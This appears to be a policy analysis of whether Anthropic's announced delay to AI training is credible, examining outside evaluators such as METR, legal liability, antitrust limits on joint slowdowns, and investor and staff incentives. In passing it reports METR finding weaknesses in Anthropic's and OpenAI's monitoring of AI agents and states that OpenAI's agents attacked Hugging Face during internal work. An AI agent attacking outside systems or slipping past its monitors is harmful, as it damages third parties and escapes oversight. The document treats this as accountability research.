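An extension would be the strongest evidence of restraint. In November Anthropic could choose a convenient length for the delay, but extending it in January would mean giving up more time because the work had fallen short, after rivals had already had two months to advance. Starting in January would still be consistent with a sincere promise, since six weeks may be enough to finish a well-defined security project. Six weeks is less likely to be enough for alignment work, and Anthropic has not announced a test for when that work is done.

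The 14-day wait will take longer to judge. Its first real test will come when Anthropic finishes a model that would noticeably speed up its research and a rival has just released something better. Anthropic could make the wait easier to judge by publishing the date each such model finished training and the date its researchers began using it to develop the next one.

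## Outside inspection and legal liability as ways to make promises hold

If Anthropic started its postponed training run before January, people outside the company would have no direct way to know. A company can make such a promise easier to believe by giving up some control, for instance by letting an inspector report on it or by making statements that a court can punish it for if they prove false. How much this helps depends on whether the outsider can detect a breach and act on it, and on how easily the company can cancel the arrangement.

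### The evaluators inside Anthropic

In September Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes attacking new models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards.

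Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had since started to give METR's team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that specializes in biological risks, and had begun talks with Hugging Face.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees have Anthropic equipment, workspace and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can make METR remove sensitive information in categories fixed in advance, and Anthropic decides what falls into them.

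That power could matter in January, because METR might see a training run begin early and be unable to publish the fact. Anthropic gives "compute or training information" as an example of commercially sensitive material, and the start date of a run is arguably training information. In its autumn work at Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose that the company had removed something important, which would at least warn readers. Anthropic could resolve the problem by agreeing now that evaluators may always publish whether it has kept a public promise.

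### Who pays the inspectors

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic thinks the money should come from a shared pool or from government, but neither source exists yet. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's own criteria rule out evaluators that hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is too big to depend on one client's fees, but its operational independence is less clear because it uses Claude Code so heavily.

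METR took no money from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, only free use of the company's models. It has other backers, and in August it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. Critics worry more about personal ties. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that many METR employees would fail the independence rules that apply to accountants.

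An experiment in India suggests that how auditors are paid matters a good deal to how honestly they report. Factories in Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In the experiment (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*), a randomly chosen group of factories instead got auditors who were paid a fixed fee from a central pool and whose readings were spot-checked by other inspectors. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so the source of the money may explain only part of the effect. But a handful of rich AI companies could easily set up a shared pool, and spot checks would cost them little.

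### METR's assessment of the speed-up

The best test of embedded evaluation so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

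METR measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. It fitted one trend to scores from March 2024 to October 2025 and another to scores since then. The second trend rises 1.9 times as fast as the first, so the past year brought nearly two years of progress at the old pace.

| Way of estimating | Current pace compared with the earlier one |
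|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Main analysis, 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later jump, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR settled on "around twice" for well-specified tasks, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and that much of the evidence may not apply to messier real-world work.

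Readers cannot check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second opinion would be most useful.

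Earlier inspections were more open. In February and March 2026, METR examined the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to the companies' most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, with noted exceptions, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. They were probably more open because a rival would gain little from learning how another company's agents misbehave, but a great deal from learning how that company speeds up its research. Outsiders would need evidence about the speed of research to judge promises to slow down, and that is the evidence companies have the strongest reason to hide.

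### The August report

METR did catch Anthropic in a misleading statement. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR could also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR's figure of 1.97 came from one indicator in the private version, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

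The public wording was defensible as a report of the central estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close that estimate was to a threshold at which Anthropic's own policy required more safeguards. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. An outsider could not have made that criticism without access to the private version, and Anthropic let METR publish it.

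Five days after the review came out, Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, citing forecasts rather than METR's findings. The timing suggests the inspection may have had some effect, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares, which gave its lawyers their own reasons to want a complete disclosure.

This was METR's second critical review in six months. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's case that its February models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the case relied on a staff survey that was too small and loosely worded, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Embedded evaluators can evidently find errors that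 embarrass the companies that host them.

### What an evaluator can do about a breach

The arrangement is stronger at detection than at enforcement. METR can publish its findings, but it can't stop a training run or impose a fine. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few people. The nuclear operators' inspectors, by contrast, could take a bad result to a regulator with the power to close the plant.

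The objection about authority is correct. Staff numbers seem less of a problem, at least for finding technical faults. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, which METR described in March. In October METR reported a similar result at OpenAI, where a METR employee worked with someone from the research group Redwood Research. One or two specialists can find such faults because they choose where to look. Proving that a large company has not secretly begun a training run is harder, since inspectors would have to know about all of its computers.

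Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that much of the talk about "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because AI companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify. Cotra argues that evaluators should instead produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Rival companies could then copy methods that work, outside scientists could join the debate, and everybody could judge how good the evaluators are. Without published evidence, a company could hire a friendly evaluator without anyone knowing.

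By that standard the November assessment fell short, although Anthropic chose the removals and METR disclosed them. Anthropic's reason has some merit, because publishing methods for faster research would speed up the race that Amodei wants to slow. A government office or a second evaluator could review the full evidence without revealing it to rivals. The start of a training run is an easier case, because it is one of the few facts about a frontier company that an evaluator can check with a yes or no, and publishing the answer helps rivals very little.

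Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. METR could then tell the public that it had been shut out, which would look bad for Anthropic, but a company that had decided to break a major promise might accept that. A company can also have honest reasons to restrict an evaluator. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they got nothing sensitive. Every outside team with employee-like access gives spies another target. Anthropic has set itself a 15 December deadline to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their independence. A legal right of access would be the obvious way to make the arrangement hard to revoke.

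### Employees who talk to outsiders

Evaluators learn a lot from employees, who have to feel safe talking to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

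The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while raising a real concern. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair, because neither what the researchers told METR nor the exact rule OpenAI says they broke is public. If three specialists whose work involved an outside evaluator can lose their jobs over how they dealt with it, their former colleagues will probably say less, whoever is right, unless the company tells them clearly what they may share. OpenAI had not shut METR out, however, since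 METR published its findings on OpenAI's monitoring system 13 days later.

The law protects some of these conversations but probably not the most useful ones. California's SB 53 forbids AI developers from punishing employees responsible for managing critical safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the act. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but doesn't list private evaluators. A researcher who takes a concern to the attorney general is therefore better protected than one who takes it to a METR employee working inside the company. A company could extend the protection itself by promising in its employment contracts not to retaliate against staff for anything they tell an evaluator in good faith.

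Contracts can also discourage insiders from criticizing a company. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticized the company. It dropped the terms after journalists exposed them. Few people had known about the terms because the agreements also barred signers from mentioning them.

When Anthropic listed its shares, its employees gained some protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which covers employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor or a federal agency. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, also pays people 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their tips lead to large penalties. An engineer who knew that Anthropic had lied to investors about the date of a training run could have a financial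 reason to tell the SEC, and the company could not legally have the engineer sign away the right to do so.

### Laws that punish false promises

Nobody forced Amodei to announce a delay, but once a company makes a statement like that, several laws may apply to it.

| Law | Who can bring a case | Use against frontier safety promises so far |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | One public allegation; no known penalty |
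| New York's RAISE Act | The state's attorney general | None; due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Federal law on deceptive business claims | The Federal Trade Commission | No known case |
| State consumer protection laws | State attorneys general | Pending suits over whether ChatGPT was as safe as OpenAI claimed |
| Securities law | The SEC and shareholders | No known case |

SB 53 applies most directly. It holds large developers to their published frameworks and also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. That ban could cover essays and press releases as well as frameworks. But the act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that sincerely promised to wait until January and then changed its mind would probably not violate it. The company probably would violate it by starting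 early and telling the public that it was still waiting.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In the earlier worked example, a six-week delay cost a company with a three-month lead an expected $5 billion, which is five thousand times as much. The fine would not deter a company that cared only about money, even if the company was certain to be caught. New York's act allows up to $3 million for repeated violations, which changes little. An official finding that a company had lied about catastrophic risk would hurt it much more through damage to its reputation than through the fine.

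The one prominent allegation under SB 53 shows how hard it would be to get such a finding. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without the safeguards that its framework required for a model with High hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous. A court would have to decide what OpenAI had meant by it. Vague drafting therefore permits more conduct and makes violations harder to prove.

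### Deceiving customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. It has applied this rule to AI products when it could measure whether the claim was true. In 2025, for example, it acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate although the detector had been 53% accurate in a test.

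A promise about training fits the rule less well. The FTC would have to show that the delay mattered to customers, most of whom choose a model for its quality and price. The company could also argue that it had described a plan and later changed it. The FTC could more easily act against a false claim that an outside evaluator had checked a model before release, since some business customers rely on such claims and the FTC can establish whether the check took place.

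The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead it obtains an order, often lasting twenty years, and can fine the company for violating it. Facebook promised users more privacy than it gave them, accepted an order in 2012, and paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating the order. Seven years is far too long for a promise about the next six weeks, but a company can't rewrite an FTC order the way it can rewrite its own safety framework.

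States have begun to use their own consumer laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed in October. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI points to its protections for young users. These suits are the most serious attempt yet to hold an AI company to its statements about safety, but they concern injuries to people who used a product, and a company can break a promise to pause without injuring anyone.

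### Deceiving shareholders

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, so investors can now sue if its statements mislead them. The rules are strictest for the offering documents. Investors who bought in the offering have to prove only that an important statement in those documents was false or misleading, not that anyone meant to deceive them. Congress gave companies some protection for forecasts but excluded initial public offerings from it. This helps explain why Anthropic was so careful in the weeks before the sale when it described how much its research had sped up.

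Amodei announced the training delay eleven days after the listing, so the ordinary rule against securities fraud applies. An investor would have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, and that the falsehood caused a loss. The need to prove a loss is a serious weakness. If Anthropic secretly started training early, and its next model sold well and its shares rose, the public would have borne the risk that the delay was meant to reduce, but shareholders would have lost nothing and would have no claim.

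Securities regulators have punished false statements about safety in other industries. The mining company Vale paid about $56 million in 2023 to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the stability of its dams, one of which had collapsed and killed 270 people. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 over its assurances about the 737 MAX, after two crashes had killed 346 people. In both cases the SEC acted on records that investigators found after a disaster. It has brought far fewer cases over broken safety promises that had not yet hurt anyone.

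Courts also tend not to hold companies liable for lofty language. When Hewlett-Packard's chief executive left over violations of its ethics code, shareholders sued because the company had advertised the code. In 2017 a federal appeals court in California rejected the suit because such codes are aspirational. Courts would probably treat Amodei's "we would stop" the same way. "We moved the start of pretraining from November to January" is much closer to a statement of fact, and a company that wants investors to believe it should make more statements of that kind. But lawyers may advise the opposite, and a company that fears lawsuits may publish vaguer promises or none.

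### Who can overrule the chief executive

Anthropic and OpenAI both have unusual corporate structures, which their founders present as protection against commercial pressure.

| Body | What it can block | What it can't block |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's board, under its public benefit duty | Any company decision | Nothing in principle, but the duty does not compel it to act |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Directors it no longer trusts, by replacing those it elects | A training run or release directly |
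| OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI's directors, by removing them | Day-to-day decisions |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The release of a model | Training, on the wording of OpenAI's undertakings |

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This mostly permits them to put safety ahead of profit, rather than forcing them to. If Anthropic delays a profitable model and investors complain, the directors can answer that the law required them to weigh safety too. If they don't delay it, members of the public can't sue them for neglecting safety. Only shareholders can, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Many funds own that much of Anthropic, but few of them invested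 with the aim of slowing it down.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power. Anthropic designed it so that trustees with no financial stake in the company would eventually choose a majority of the directors. They could in theory install a board that ordered a pause. But replacing directors takes longer than starting a training run, and as Mowshowitz noted, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trustees would also need to learn of a breach in time, and they depend on management or on evaluators who report to them for that information.

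When OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object, because they supervise charities and a charity controlled the business. OpenAI assured them that the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would keep the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' profits. A committee of the foundation can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

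These commitments are the hardest for either company to undo, since OpenAI would have to explain any retreat to two law enforcement officials who could take it to court. But they don't cover what most needs restraint. The committee's strongest stated power is to halt a release, not a training run, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal work. The committee is not publicly known to have used its power, which could mean that management has always been careful enough or that the committee has been reluctant to act.

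A board's legal authority may also fail in a conflict. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which had full legal control of the company, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of whom held valuable shares they would soon be able to sell, and Altman was back within five days. Directors who order a long pause would need the support of much of the staff.

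### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

The evidence from game theory favors promises that depend on what rivals do, but American antitrust law is an obstacle to making them in the obvious way, by contract with those rivals. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as one of the worst kinds. Because this prohibition applies to agreements, a company remains free to slow down alone.

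A good motive is not a complete defense to an antitrust claim. In the 1970s a society of American engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, holding that only Congress, not the courts, can excuse a restraint because competition itself is dangerous. AI companies that agreed to limit how fast their models improve would be making much the same argument, although they could point to a far greater danger.

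Agreements about technical progress can break the law too. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the rules required. Unlike the carmakers, who held back a technology that protected the public, AI companies would be holding back one they consider dangerous. A regulator might treat them differently for that reason, but a company's lawyers would not want to rely on it.

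American enforcement is less predictable. In 2019 the Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into four carmakers that had agreed with California to meet stricter emission limits than federal rules required. It closed the case a few months later without taking action. Companies under such an investigation lose time and pay legal fees even if they have done nothing wrong. Private plaintiffs who prove an antitrust violation can also collect three times their losses.

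The line between acting alone and agreeing is not always clear. If Anthropic announces a delay and OpenAI decides for its own reasons to copy it, neither has broken the law. If Anthropic announces that it will extend the delay only if OpenAI does the same, that is closer to an offer. In 2010 U-Haul settled an FTC complaint that it had invited a competitor to raise truck rental prices, partly through remarks on a public call with investors, although the competitor never accepted. A conditional pause like the one Irving proposes is therefore legally riskier than an unconditional one, and the risk grows as the condition becomes more precise.

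Companies can coordinate in some ways that carry less antitrust risk. They can set common safety standards through an open process run by technical experts. Courts judge such standards more leniently than agreements to limit output. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. In July 2020 the department told six drug companies within weeks that they could share information about manufacturing antibody treatments for Covid-19. But those companies wanted to increase supply, and a plan to hold back better products would be harder to get approved by an administration whose president has ruled out "putting on brakes". Rivals may also lobby together for a compulsory slowdown, because antitrust law protects joint appeals to the government even when the law they seek would restrict competition among them.

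## What investors, customers, staff and the public reward

Rivals can't easily agree to slow down together, so a company that holds back alone needs some other reason to think it won't lose by it. It might have one if investors pay more for a careful company, customers trust it, and good researchers prefer to work there. A company that gained in this way would keep its promises out of self-interest, and outsiders would have less need to inspect or sue it.

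### Anthropic's shares on the day of the delay

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45 on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the postponed training run, ABC News reported. 정 (2026) put the gain in the company's market value at $190 billion in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, an article for the South Korean news site iNews24. The article attributes the rise to greater trust in the company, but also to bargain hunters, since the shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before.

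Economists usually test such explanations with an event study. They work out from a hundred or more trading days how a share normally moves with the market, and subtract that from its move on the day of the news:

unexplained move = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β is its sensitivity to the market. They then test whether the unexplained move is large compared with the share's ordinary swings. Anthropic had traded for only six days before 30 November, too few to estimate α, β or the size of those swings. A crude version sets α to 0 and β to 1 and compares 30 November with the previous trading day, using figures from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026).

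| | Friday 27 November | Monday 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +10.98% | +15.86% |
| Nasdaq Composite index | +2.31% | +1.45% |
| Difference | 8.7 points | 14.4 points |

Amodei announced nothing on the Friday, but the shares beat the index by almost nine points. If the shares had been as sensitive to the market on Monday as on Friday, the market would explain a rise of about 7%, and other factors would explain the other 9%.

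Other news may also have moved share prices that day. Nolan reported weekend rumors that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption, though some experts thought them overblown. 정 cites a Reuters report that the company had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Investors may have taken this as proof of how good its models are. Shares in the security company Palo Alto Networks rose 10.14%, and Alphabet, Google's parent, gained 7.35% after an investment bank praised its Gemini Neon model. Reuters' *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound* (2026) describes the whole day as a recovery from a sell-off in AI shares.

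The timing also gives little support to the safety explanation. Nolan reports that the shares opened about 7% up after the announcement, so more than half of the day's gain came later, when anyone interested had had time to read the essay. The delay may also have been partly known already. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), the prospectus for the share offering had disclosed that Anthropic put off pretraining a new base model for over a month to guard against theft of its weights. If that was the same delay, investors and rivals could have known the main points eleven days earlier.

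The delay's direct cost would be too small to see in the share price. The $5 billion loss in the earlier worked example is about 0.4% of Anthropic's value that Friday, and the price was moving by nine points without any such news, so it can't show whether investors approved of the loss. The share price does count against the idea that investors panic whenever a company slows down. If they had expected a six-week delay to cost Anthropic a fifth of its value, the other news would have had to be extremely good to offset that.

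### Investors' hold over the two companies

Shareholders who disliked the delay could sell but could not outvote the management. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the seven founders' joint company 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. The share price still matters because Anthropic pays for more computing power every year. Mowshowitz found in the filing that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October and computing commitments of roughly $800 billion. It has to earn or raise the difference, and a falling share price would mean raising money on worse terms.

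Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress and revenue growth, so they bought shares knowing the risk. But Mowshowitz thinks the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that Anthropic's AI improves its own successors, and he says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Investors who bought into that plan can easily accept a six-week delay, but a lasting limit on self-improvement would be harder to accept.

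OpenAI chose not to go public for now. Asked about a listing in September, Altman said, "I would say not 2026", and cited the work still to do on safety and alignment and on cooperation between industry and governments. Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that Altman thought it was a bad time to list. According to Berkowitz, Altman also argued that OpenAI could do its safety work better as a private company.

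That is plausible, since a private company doesn't have to explain a paused training run to the whole market. But OpenAI still needs money from private investors, who also want a return. It had commercial reasons to wait, too. Anthropic was reporting profits and, in Karpf's words, "beating OpenAI at its own game", so a listing that autumn would have invited an unflattering comparison. By staying private, OpenAI also avoided a filing like the one in which Anthropic had to tell investors how fast its research was accelerating. The decision to wait therefore weakened one pressure against restraint but left outsiders with less information about whether OpenAI was restraining itself.

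The date of a share offering appears to be weak evidence of sincerity, even to Karpf, who uses it that way. He suggests that putting off a listing is the test of sincerity, which should make Altman seem more sincere than Amodei. Yet he thinks that Amodei believes what he says and that Altman does not.

### Customers and prices

Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* reported that talk of pacing in September unsettled some start-ups that buy from the two companies. A start-up that sells software built on another company's model often plans on the next version being better or cheaper, so a slowdown can upset its plans even if nothing it uses today changes. Their concern doesn't mean they will leave, though, and if every leading supplier slows down, they will have few alternatives.

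The switching that journalists have documented was instead about discounts. *AI: Anthropic's Margin, OpenAI's Opportunity* (Parekh, 2026) summarizes a report that the business software company Rippling had moved coding work from Anthropic to OpenAI, and that OpenAI was offering discounts to other large customers, including Replit and a US bank. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* explains that Anthropic had taken a hard line on discounts once customers used up what they had bought, which gave OpenAI an opening.

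By the time Parekh wrote, in late October, OpenAI had canceled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra and paused training of its latest models, while Anthropic had not yet announced any delay. So some customers were moving to the company that had more visibly held back, because it was cheaper. A few customers are not enough to establish a pattern, but they suggest that price matters more to business buyers than a modest delay. They also show how easily someone could blame a delay for losses it didn't cause.

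Anthropic's sales kept growing after Amodei called for a slower pace. 中财网's *Anthropic延迟AI模型训练 安全优先ANT股仍看好* (2026), from a Chinese financial portal, puts its annualized revenue at $81 billion at the end of October, $10 billion more than a month earlier. Mowshowitz notes that growth had slowed between July and September, but Amodei's essay appeared with less than three weeks of that quarter left, so it can hardly have been the main reason. These figures don't show what happens when a company falls behind, because in September and October Anthropic had only talked about slowing down. Nobody has yet published figures on how many customers a frontier company lost because of a safety delay.

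### What employees have signed

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Stan (2026) stresses in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they wanted to make a slowdown possible later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. By September there were 1,386 signatories. They wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

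The signatories include Amodei, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, was less fatalistic and wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

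The statement is weak evidence of what staff at AI companies think, because the signatories selected themselves and nobody has said how many colleagues saw the text and declined. Signing was also fairly safe, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the statement, and employees could agree with all of it and still keep training new models. The claim that no company can slow down alone also suits the companies, because it gives them an excuse not to try. Within five months, OpenAI and Anthropic had each postponed some training without waiting for the other, so the pressure the signatories describe is real, but companies can sometimes resist it.

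Employees can reward or punish a company more directly by joining it or leaving. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in the months before the delay, some because they thought it was pushing the industry toward AI that improves itself. One former employee, Jacob Coxon, spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. The following week, the news site Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Its report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*.

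Amodei announced the training delay six days after the Axios report. He may have been responding partly to his own staff, although the decision to move the November start date must have come earlier. Two dozen sources can't establish what most employees think, and people who leave in protest lose their influence over the company. Staff pressure can also work in the opposite direction, as it did in 2023 when OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless Altman came back. Employees who own shares gained from the rise on 30 November, whatever they thought of the delay.

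### Worried people who keep buying

In a poll AP-NORC published in October 2026 (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), 64% of US adults said AI is developing too fast. A company that slows down is therefore doing roughly what most of the public says it wants.

There is little sign that this opinion changes what people buy. In September OpenAI had more would-be subscribers than it could serve, and Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by $10 billion in the month of the poll. Someone who thinks the field is moving too fast has no strong reason to cancel one subscription, since they would lose a useful tool without slowing anything down. Much of the money also comes from businesses, whose purchasing managers are responsible for budgets rather than for AI's effects on the world.

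Public opinion probably works better through politics. Berkowitz observed that legislators had realized, 51 days before the midterm elections, that they could win votes by cracking down on AI. Berkowitz added that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown "not on its terms". This fits the theory that companies restrain themselves to forestall a law. A poll can then strengthen a promise even if no customer acts on it, but only while companies think legislators are serious.

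### The race to the top

Amodei thinks these rewards can be made to work systematically. In his November essay, he describes a company that shows responsible practices are possible and uses "market-like forces" to get its rivals to copy them. He calls this a "race to the top", which is different from racing to build safe AI before somebody else builds an unsafe version.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. He writes that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. When such a candidate accepts, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He reports sometimes seeing a similar effect with customers and the media.

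Amodei's account is believable, because frontier companies compete for a small number of researchers. But it rests on his word, and he names neither the practices nor the rivals. He also hears mainly from people who chose Anthropic. Even if he is right about practices in general, a pause is an unusual practice. A rival can admit outside evaluators without losing much time, as OpenAI promised to do after Anthropic, but copying a pause means giving up what the companies are competing for. Some gifted researchers would also rather work where the next model is being trained.

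Mowshowitz likes the recruiting mechanism but suspects that it can mislead. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has reason to praise its safety work, and may then repeat the praise to a rival company, which overestimates how much recruits care about safety. He concedes that the result is usually good, since the rival adopts a better practice. But the rival could drop the practice once it discovered its mistake.

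Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic has to run two races at once. Amodei admits that the race to the top works better for the company in the lead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". So Anthropic builds stronger models to gain influence, which makes its rivals build faster too. Mowshowitz would accept that acceleration if the "top" were high enough, but he thinks Anthropic's standards are still badly inadequate for superintelligence. He adds that Amodei concedes the method also works from second place, but less powerfully. That weakens the argument for leading, although a company far behind would presumably persuade nobody.

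Karpf, who wants government to set the pace, objects to the arrangement whether or not it works. He expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. One of his better arguments is about the labor market. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators work beside Anthropic's staff, have the same skills and earn a fifth as much, he argues, they will eventually apply to work there, and they are unlikely to be hard on a future employer. Amodei doesn't want to rely on reputation alone, since the laws he proposes would bind Anthropic too.

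### Evidence that would separate these views

Anthropic could check much of Amodei's claim from its own records. It could publish how many candidates named each practice, and compare when candidates told rivals about a practice with when the rivals adopted it. An anonymous survey that included researchers who turned Anthropic down would show whether safety matters to recruits in general or only to those who want to please Anthropic.

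Assessing Mowshowitz's objection requires comparing the two races. Suppose that each time Anthropic takes the lead, its rivals bring their next models forward by two months, but its example persuades them to spend two extra weeks on testing. Those models would still come out about six weeks earlier, even if everything Amodei says about recruits is true. Nobody has measured either effect. Researchers could start with the dates on which rivals changed their plans, which journalists usually can't see but an embedded evaluator might.

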